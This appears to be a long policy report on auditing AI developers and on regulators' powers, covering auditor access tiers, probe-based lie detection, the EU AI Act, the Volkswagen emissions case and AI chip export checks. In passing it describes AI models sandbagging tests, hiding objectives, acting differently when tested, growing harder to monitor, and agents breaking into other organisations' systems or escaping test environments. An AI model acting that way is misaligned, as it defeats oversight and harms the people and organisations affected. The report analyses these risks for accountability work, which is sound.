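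Interviews help auditors interpret such documents. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to know who wrote a document, what that person was responsible for and what incentives they faced. A safety report by someone whose bonus depended on the release date deserves a closer look. Staff may also describe habits the written policy does not mention, such as skipping a step when a deadline is near.

Accounts of computing power can point to AI systems that a company has not mentioned. If the company's records explain only 80% of its chip-hours, the auditor has reason to ask about the rest. The gap may come from a hidden training run or from poor bookkeeping, which would itself suggest that the company does not fully know what its researchers are doing. At the lower assurance levels, however, the auditor mostly has to take claims about computing power on trust.

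### When more data can replace deeper access

Companies resist giving auditors access to model internals, so it would be useful to know whether auditors could manage with something else. In their November 2026 study, Goyal and colleagues varied three resources together. *Access* ranged from the model's final output to its hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and output. *Data* was the number of questions and answers the auditor had, and *compute* was the size of the *probe*, a small neural network that analysed them. The researchers trained the probe on examples with known answers and ran it 64 times for each combination of resources.

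In one task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Making the probe larger reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the auditor estimated the gap well from the outputs alone. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so seeing more of them usually helps more than seeing how the model produced them.

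Deeper access mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. In this task, the auditor submitted a query, and the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input, chosen to make the answer look plausible. The researchers used 1,500 small models and measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe would score a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

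An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries or the size of its probe, because a "yes" contains no trace of the input that produced it. On average, seeing the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, seeing the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The layer between them added almost nothing. More queries helped an auditor with deeper access, but only up to about 100 per model.

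The developer in this experiment swapped the input but gave the auditor the resulting hidden-layer calculations unaltered. A more determined developer might fabricate those too. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers consistently is harder than changing one answer, but that detecting such a fake would require a sophisticated probe and many samples. Access to internals therefore still depends partly on the developer's honesty, unless the auditor can run the model on a computer that the developer does not control.

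For the third task, the researchers used four published language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The probe had to tell lies from honest replies, using up to 3,000 transcripts per model. More data made up for some of the missing access, though usually not all of it. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised AUROC by about 0.17 without access to hidden layers and by about 0.06 with it. On average, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 from 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. One hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts gave 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times as large added little.

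Results for individual models differed from these averages. With only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral's was also the only model for which more data could make up for the missing hidden layers. A rule that sets the necessary access based on tests of one model might therefore be wrong for another.

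A larger problem for auditors is that the probes did not generalise well. The researchers trained them on models instructed to lie about true-or-false statements. With the most data and full access, AUROC averaged 0.99 on this kind of lie but only 0.67 on kinds the probes had not been trained on. One of these was a model under pressure choosing a different answer from the one it would normally give, and here the probes performed at about chance on two of the models. Beyond about 560 transcripts, more training data tended to worsen results on unfamiliar lies, presumably because the probes became specialised in the kind they were trained on. Auditors usually do not know in advance what form deception will take, so 0.67 may be a better guide than 0.99 to how well the probes would work in an audit.

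So more data can replace access when the outputs contain the answer, as with the fairness gap, and can sometimes partly replace it in lie detection. More data cannot replace access when the auditor sees only bare predictions that the developer may have swapped. The study covered only three purposes and used very small models for two of its tasks. It did not test documents, logs or interviews, though Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their method to them.

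### Access tiers and the security objection

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not specify what that includes. Charnock and colleagues propose three tiers of access to make the term more concrete. The tiers cover three things that companies tend to negotiate separately: access to the model, information about it and time.

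- AL1 allows the evaluator to query the model and provides minimal information. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- AL2 adds limited access to internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible words, and substantial information about how the company built and tested it. It might suit a large jump in capability.
- AL3 gives full access to the model's internals, including the ability to retrain it for a test, and comprehensive information. It might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

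Charnock and colleagues interpret these tiers as matching the Code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, and they expect the standards to shift over time. The tiers differ from assurance levels. AL3 describes how closely an evaluator can examine a model, while AAL-3 describes how much confidence an auditor can have about a company. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model for three weeks would learn a lot about that model but might never find out that the company has others.

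The main argument for giving auditors more than query access is that queries can miss things. Safeguards may hide what a model could do without them, and a model may deliberately underperform in a test. In one experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered an objective that its developers had hidden in it, but a team limited to queries did not. In another, lie detectors that used a model's internals were only slightly better than those that did not. Charnock and colleagues add that more access and time can prevent exaggerated findings, because evaluators can repeat tests and understand their context.

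Developers object that every additional permission creates another way for secrets to leak. Evaluators who see word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and architecture. Those who test a version without safeguards could misuse it or reveal how to bypass the safeguards. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising visitors also takes staff away from other work.

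Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries already manage similar risks. Evaluators could run approved operations on a model's internals through a controlled interface without being able to copy its weights. They could read sensitive documents in a room at the company, use accounts that expire automatically, and see only what their part of the audit requires. Brundage and colleagues point to mergers, where special teams examine a competitor's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. They also want to prevent the developer from watching the auditor's tests and training the model to pass them.

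This is a reasonable answer for documents and interviews, because lawyers and financial auditors have long handled secrets this way. It is less convincing for the largest models. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested protected hardware that keeps both the model and the auditor's tests private, but only on small systems outside commercial use. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such tools probably need to be more efficient before companies can use them reliably at scale. For now, much of the security would come from contracts and supervised rooms, and a developer could still object that a contract cannot recover a stolen model.

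### What an auditor may infer from a refusal

A company can refuse access for a good reason or because the records would embarrass it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an *adverse inference* when a company refuses without adequate justification, which means treating the refusal as evidence that the withheld material is unfavourable. They want a fair process for settling disagreements over refusals, since privacy law, trade secrets or export controls may prevent a company from showing a record to a particular person.

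They cite as precedents the international and American standards for financial auditors, which are milder. A financial auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence normally qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, and does not presume that the accounts are false. Declining to give an opinion resembles the verdict "undecidable" in Zhao and colleagues' scheme. An adverse inference goes further because it resolves the uncertainty against the company. It cannot prove a violation, since honest and dishonest companies may refuse in the same words.

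A company's refusal to show its test logs is stronger evidence of a damaging result when companies without one rarely refuse. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 companies have a damaging test result, and 80 of them refuse to show their logs. If 20% of the other 900 (180 companies) also refuse, out of concern for trade secrets, a refusal raises the probability of a damaging result from 10% to 31% (80 of 260). If a secure reading room removes most of that concern, so that only 2% of the 900 (18 companies) refuse, the probability after a refusal is 82% (80 of 98).

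Safe ways of sharing records therefore protect companies that cooperate and make it harder for the others to explain a refusal. If companies expect auditors to infer bad results from a refusal, those with good results have a reason to share them. The auditor must still be willing to publish an unfavourable conclusion about a client, and somebody has to act on it. Under most contracts, the client can switch auditors, and the accord gives nobody the power to make a company hand over the missing record.

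## Regulators' powers to compel information

When a company refuses to give an auditor a record, the auditor can complain, infer that the record is unfavorable to the company, or withdraw from the audit. A regulator with compulsory powers can order the company to answer and fine it if it does not. The order can cover questions that the company would never have accepted in a contract, such as who decided that a worrying test result did not matter.

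The company itself answers a regulator's demand for information, so the regulator may only get another record that the company wrote. But if the law punishes incomplete answers, a company that submits a log with a missing entry as its full answer can be fined, provided that somebody finds the omission.

How well a fine for false answers deters a company depends largely on the chance of discovery. If a developer has an annual turnover of €20 billion and the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, a false answer could bring a fine of up to €600 million. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected fine is at most €30 million, which may be less than the cost of delaying a major release. If an outside record of the same events raises that chance to 50%, the expected fine could reach €300 million. Regulators that can impose penalties therefore still need independent records.

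Regulators may also be able to order a company to preserve evidence. In Zhao and colleagues' email case, the firm received a milder verdict if it lost a grant log than if it kept one. A preservation order reduces this advantage, because losing the log after the order is itself a violation.

Requiring approval before sale shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the company. A regulator must establish a violation to fine a company, but it can often refuse approval because the evidence is inconclusive. The company then has a strong reason to supply better evidence.

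### Volkswagen's emissions tests

In the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new model year. Carmakers run most of the emissions tests themselves, on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed these tests from the 2009 model year onwards because their software detected the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road. The laboratory readings were accurate, but they misrepresented the cars' emissions in normal use.

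In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that had met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The measurements could not show what caused the discrepancy or whether anybody had intended it.

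The EPA and California's air regulator then asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall that was supposed to fix the problem. California retested the cars in 2015 and still found excess emissions. According to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen admitted using the software only after the agencies made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. The admission came more than a year after the university published its measurements.

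Volkswagen had been legally required to disclose such software in its applications since 2009, and the EPA could have demanded details at any time. The truth still took six years to come out, because the company lied and nobody at the agency had enough reason to suspect it. Road tests eventually gave the agency that reason, and the threat to future sales pressured the company to disclose. It is hard to say whether either would have been enough alone.

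Preserving records also mattered. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to charges that included obstruction of justice and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. According to the statement of facts in the case, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents after a company lawyer hinted that an order to keep them was coming. Investigators later recovered some of them.

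An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Thompson and colleagues could measure emissions from a few ordinary cars on public roads because the cars were on general sale, but people outside an AI company cannot obtain a model that only its staff use. An AI regulator may therefore need legal powers to make a similar measurement.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

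The EU AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from the AI systems that companies build with them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the models. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission may request the documentation that the Act requires a provider to write, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for false answers. The provider must reply and may do so through lawyers, but it remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

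For a model such as GPT-6 Astra, the Commission could presumably use this power to request the results of every pre-release safety evaluation, including unpublished ones, and to ask how OpenAI reached its conclusion about the remaining risk. This information would go beyond the evaluation system's log, but the Commission would still rely on OpenAI to search its own files.

If that information is insufficient to assess compliance, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It may also do so, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists, to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including the source code.

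Source code alone would reveal little about a language model, because most of what the model has learned is in its weights. The Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, allow it access to the weights, the computers that host the model, and tools for inspecting and changing the system's state while somebody uses it. This may include every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also set minimum connection speeds, so that a provider can't comply formally by offering a connection too slow for serious testing.

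The rules also allow the Commission to make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. This addresses Brundage and colleagues' concern that a developer might train its model to pass the tests, but it leaves the provider with less evidence if an evaluator misuses the access. The rules require the outside experts to keep information confidential and have suitable security procedures.

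On paper, these terms are much stronger than those METR had when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. Under Article 92, the Commission decides what access the evaluation needs. The provider may object to an expert but does not choose one.

After an evaluation, the Commission can use *Article 93* to request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, where companies offer remedies to settle a case without a finding that they broke the law. A settlement may reduce the risk sooner, but it can leave the public without a finding about what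 happened.

Article 101 sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules for models, refusing a request for information, giving a false or incomplete answer, denying access for an evaluation, and ignoring a measure under Article 93. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such exception. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

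The provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of false or incomplete information. It generally has five years to impose a fine, but investigative steps such as a new request restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A developer that hides a test result for several years may therefore still face a penalty when the result is discovered.

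A provider does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The closest the 2026 rules come to an approval requirement is an urgent order that can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. The Commission can issue one only if it has preliminary evidence of an infringement and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It cannot keep a model off the market merely by withholding approval until the provider answers its questions, as the EPA did with Volkswagen's 2016 cars.

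### AI systems and the 2026 amendment

Member states and the Commission share enforcement of the rules for AI systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this a hybrid model. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems. Depending on the system's use, the authority may be a product regulator, a financial supervisor or a data protection authority.

*Article 74* gives these authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to the data it used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, as far as their work requires. They may see the source code only if they need it to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and if tests and checks based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. An authority investigating a hiring tool would start with its training data and test results. If the authority could not determine from these why the tool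 rejected older applicants, it could request the code, giving its reasons.

If a hiring company's tool depends on a model from another company whose records the national authority cannot obtain, the authority can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The Office then has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant. Most of these powers have little use at present because the high-risk requirements do not yet apply.

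The amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved supervision of some AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office. Under the amended Article 75, the Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. ChatGPT would fall into the first group and Grok, as a feature of the social network X, into the second. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and some systems that police forces or banks provide. A national authority that suspects a violation in the Office's area can ask it to act, and the Office must reply within four months.

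The new *Article 75a* gives the Office the powers of entry, copying and questioning described earlier, and also lets its officials seal rooms and records during an inspection. If somebody obstructs them, they can call on the national authorities and, if necessary, the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge checks that it is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not demand the Office's case file. The Office can also order a company to keep all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance.

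The article also gives the Office the general powers of EU product regulators, who may acquire samples under a false identity. An official could open an ordinary customer account and compare the chatbot's answers with those of the version the company submitted for testing. This would resemble the road tests of Volkswagen's cars.

The powers over systems and models differ in ways that affect what the Office can establish:

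| Power | General-purpose models (Articles 91 to 93 and 101) | AI systems under the AI Office (Article 75a) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and written answers | Provider must answer | Voluntary request or binding decision |
| Technical access | Model, source code, weights and hosting computers | AI system, documentation and data; source code of high-risk systems as a last resort |
| Entering premises and questioning staff there | No express power | Yes, within the EU |
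| Ordering a company to retain data | No express power | Yes |
| Maximum fine for false information | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher |

Article 99(5) of the Act, to which Article 75a refers, sets the lower fine. The law firm Steptoe summarises Article 99(5) in *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide that predates the amendment. The amendment also introduced payments that accumulate while a company fails to comply, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

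The right to question staff on site therefore depends on whether the Office is investigating a system or a model. Officials investigating ChatGPT, which is a system, could question staff at OpenAI's European offices. If the concern is a model that OpenAI uses only internally, lawyers could argue at length about whether there is a system to inspect.

### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

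The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and says formal powers are for when discussions are not enough. It held such discussions throughout the preceding year.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests for information followed on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", which in some other areas of EU law means that a company may decline to answer. Article 91 does not distinguish between requests a company may decline and requests it must answer. Providers of the most capable models received extra questions about systemic risk. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras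 cartas del AI Act* (2026) that more than 30 providers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency.

OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer questions about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. This is the clearest example so far of a regulator compelling answers because voluntary disclosure had left gaps. The Commission has published neither the documents nor the answers, so the case does not show that the compelled answers were better.

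By November, the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could begin that month.

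The companies may have a defence based on the Act's scope. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about this. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from development as well as use.

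One could reconcile the two articles by applying Article 55 to the development of a model only if the provider later sells it, or already sells an earlier version. An experimental model that never reaches the market might then stay outside the Act even if it attacks a European company. The Commission can investigate before a court decides this, but a provider that expects the court to find its model outside the Act has less reason to answer fully.

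### Document retention in the Grok case

The Commission opened its proceedings over Grok, the chatbot in X, under another law, the Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms. That law already let the Commission request information, question people, inspect premises and order a platform to keep documents. In early January 2026, after users had made Grok produce sexualised images of real women and of children, the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year.

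The Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January to establish whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's image functions before introducing them in the EU. Anybody could see the images, and researchers could count them, but the Commission needed X's internal documents and their dates to find out whether the company had assessed the risks beforehand.

By then, the public results were modest. X had announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people, though public anger and inquiries in several countries may explain this as well as the Commission's orders do. The Commission had enough material to open a case, but that does not establish that X broke the law. The retention order had not produced any published evidence and could not do so by itself, because it only preserves documents that an investigator must still request and read.

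The Commission opened an earlier case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025. If an AI investigation took as long, the developer might replace the model several times in that period, so an early order to keep the old versions and their test results could be valuable.

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act shows how regulators could combine outside tests with internal documents in a similar case. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".

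An inspector could use an ordinary account to test whether the images are reproducible. Whether the company could reasonably have foreseen them depends partly on what was generally known, but an internal warning from a safety engineer would be strong evidence that it could. The company would be unlikely to publish such a warning, so the inspector would need a document request or a retention order to obtain it.

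### California, New York and federal access

California's SB 53 relies much less on investigators. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model they release. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

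The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This helps explain why the Hugging Face breach did not trigger a mandatory report, although it was among the most serious known incidents of the year.

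SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework. OpenAI's statement that it was confident in its compliance could therefore have legal consequences if false, although the law protects certain statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A developer that redacts a published document to protect trade secrets must keep the full version for five years, which preserves some evidence for a later investigation.

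California's law does not create an equivalent of the EU's power to evaluate a model. The state's attorney general, who enforces the law, can subpoena documents and testimony under general investigative powers. In the dispute over GPT-6 Astra, a subpoena might reveal who decided that OpenAI did not need to publish the promised tiers. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of a company's revenue if it takes in $20 billion, compared with 3% under the EU rules for models.

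From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will similarly require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The shorter deadline may help regulators ask questions while logs still exist. Neither state requires the routine outside audits that Illinois will introduce in 2028.

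Publication lets anyone compare a company's promises with its conduct, which the EU's private requests do not. The Midas Project did this with OpenAI's framework without any legal powers. However, an outside group can compare only what the company has published, so it can spot a missing risk tier but not an unreported test.

A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any intention to require licences. Yet on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that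 the result is a licensing system in practice.

The order against Anthropic shows that the US government can, within days, apply the kind of pressure that made Volkswagen confess. Going 19 days without its best models presumably gave Anthropic a strong reason to answer any questions the government had. But export controls restrict who may receive a technology, without setting a safety standard that a model must meet.

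The EPA had a published emissions limit, and it published a notice explaining how Volkswagen had broken the law. By contrast, the administration was refusing to release information about the federal AI framework as of early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Officials may have learned important facts through their power to stop an AI release, but outsiders cannot check what the government tested or why it was satisfied.

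### Staff, secrecy and jurisdiction

The EU has broad legal powers but few people to use them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the first requests went to more than 30 providers, the unit had roughly one person per provider, even before it began testing models. METR needed three researchers for a single incident at a cooperating company. Christoph cites the policy group Pour Demain, which recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

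Outside experts could help the Commission, but Christoph notes that few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models. Many have worked for the companies they would examine. The 2026 rules require the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR's arrangement with Anthropic would therefore count against it, even in an evaluation of another company's model. Applying the rule strictly would protect independence but leave the Commission with fewer experts who have recent experience of frontier models.

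National authorities are further behind. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025. The delay matters more for the many hiring, education and policing systems that national authorities still supervise than for the largest developers' own products, most of which the AI Office now supervises.

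Secrecy makes it hard to judge how well regulators use their powers. In formal proceedings, the Commission must generally protect business secrets and other confidential information, though it can disclose some if there is an overriding interest. The accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts may see an unredacted file under strict conditions, but the public has no comparable right. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries.

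There are good reasons to keep this information confidential. A report on how a model broke out of its test environment could help someone repeat the attack, and companies may answer more openly if competitors cannot read the reply. But if the Commission closes a case without publishing detailed reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it spent three months examining the weights or only read a letter from the company's lawyers. A stated assurance level, which Brundage and colleagues propose for private audits, could show how thorough the investigation was without revealing secrets, but the EU rules do not require one.

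The location of evidence matters more for some powers than for others. The Commission can request documents from a provider anywhere, and engineers in California can give it remote access to a model. A company that refuses faces a fine based on its worldwide turnover and may have to withdraw the model from the EU. These penalties are a serious threat to OpenAI or Google, which earn a lot of money in the EU, but they would have little effect on a developer with no European business whose model people can download freely.

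Article 75a does not allow officials to enter a foreign office or data centre, and they may depend on the provider to say which foreign records exist. Uuk describes an open letter in which three policy groups, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, object that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. The groups call on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. They also urge the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

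### Questions that a regulator does not know to ask

A request under Article 91 must specify the information it seeks, so the Commission needs some idea of what may be missing. The Commission had not yet gained its enforcement powers when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. If OpenAI had not disclosed the breach and Hugging Face had not noticed it, the Commission might have had no reason to ask.

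Regulators can reduce this problem by letting outsiders report their suspicions. The AI Office now has a public complaints tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that companies that build products on another firm's model can also report suspected violations. Such a company might notice that a model behaves differently from its documentation, much as Thompson and colleagues noticed that cars behaved differently on the road.

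Broad questions can also uncover incidents that officials have never heard of. The Commission's request for the number of incidents obliges OpenAI and Anthropic to disclose such cases, and makes the companies liable if they knowingly or carelessly leave one out. The request's value depends on what counts as an incident. Under California's definition, a company could truthfully report none in a year when its agents had broken into another company's systems. For such a request to be useful, regulators would have to define the term more widely, for example as any unauthorised access by a model to a computer outside its test environment, and ask which logs the company searched to produce the number.

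## Physical inspection and the tracking of exported AI chips

A regulator that asks a company where its AI chips are will get another document, which an inspector can check by going to the address and looking at the chips. US export controls are a good test of how much such a visit adds, because officials already inspect exported chips abroad and, according to prosecutors, smugglers have already tried to fool the inspectors.

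The US Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China or Hong Kong. The requirement also covers re-exports, so a data-centre company in Malaysia that bought its servers legally would still need a licence to ship them on to China.

Chips often change hands several times before anyone switches them on. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers such as Super Micro and Dell, which may sell them through distributors and smaller resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a later reseller does unless they know that it intends to divert the chips. But they must not deliberately avoid finding out, and they must ask questions when they see a warning sign, such as an order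 that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs.

### What each check can prove

Avellar and Grunewald compare methods that could be in use within about a year. Six of them concern the location of chips:

| Method | What a good result shows | Cost and access | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | The paperwork for a sample of chips agrees from the exporter to the final site | No site access; software could do much of the reading | Low |
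| On-site inspection | Equipment with the expected serial numbers was there on the day | High labour costs; entry to the site | High |
| Fixed video cameras | The equipment in view stayed in place while the cameras ran | Cheaper than visits; access to install the cameras | Medium |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Staff could show the equipment the auditor asked for | Cheaper than a visit; remote access and staff time | Medium |
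| Short-notice return request | The requested chips were near enough to reach a US office within a day or two | No travel for inspectors; secure storage and trained staff at US offices | High |
| Delay-based location check | A running chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server | Under $1 million to develop and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers; no site access | High |

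"High" means that a method is hard to evade even for well-resourced buyers linked to a state. A sophisticated smuggler could get around a "medium" method, and a moderately resourced one could defeat a "low" method alone. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, not test results. The two newest methods, return requests and delay-based checks, have no record in export enforcement, so their high ratings are especially uncertain.

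Document checks compare the licence and invoice with records from carriers and warehouses. Tracking data come from the carrier rather than the exporter, which makes a careless lie by the exporter easier to spot. But the data show only that a box moved, not what it contained, and smugglers can forge the other papers. Avellar and Grunewald think these checks are most useful for confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to prohibited customers.

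Video lets an auditor see the equipment without travelling. The main danger is that the operator could replace the live feed with AI-generated video. To make this harder, an auditor can ask staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular server or holding up a code the auditor has just given them.

For a return request, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner who had already shipped them to China would struggle to get them back in time. If a fraction *p* of a large stock is missing, the probability that a request for *n* chips includes at least one missing chip is about

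1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 10% of the chips are missing, a request for 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%, and BIS would have to request about 300 chips to raise it to 95%. The same arithmetic applies to an inspector who checks a random sample on site.

Avellar and Grunewald expect return requests to cause little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 20,000 chips would replace about 90 a year, so a request for 300 would be a considerable extra burden. Return requests therefore seem better for finding large diversions than small ones. Embassy staff would also have to recognise a replica, or a cheaper chip with a false serial number.

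The delay-based check uses a secret key inside each chip. A trusted server at a known place, called a *landmark*, sends the chip a message, and the chip uses its key to produce a reply that no other device should be able to imitate. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. If a landmark in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending its message, the round trip was at most 1,500 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. It can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can also delay the reply from a chip that is where it is supposed to be.

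Ordinary internet traffic is slower than light. If a verifier estimated distances from typical internet delays, a distant chip on a fast private line could seem close. Someone who took over a landmark could also fake the measurements, and the method works only if nobody has extracted the key from the chip. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips.

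The main limitation for catching smugglers is that a chip can reply only when it is installed and connected to a network, so the method provides no information about a chip in a box.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

A chip may be in an approved country but have an unauthorized user. Before a sale, an exporter can check the buyer's owners, directors and business against company registers and US lists of restricted firms. Avellar and Grunewald give thorough identity checks a medium rating. They give a low rating to comparing the buyer's declared use with its line of business, because smugglers can set up or buy a front company whose business would plausibly need the chips.

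A Chinese developer can also rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and inspectors would still find every chip in its place. According to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of such rentals in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access, although a bill in Congress would give BIS power to do so.

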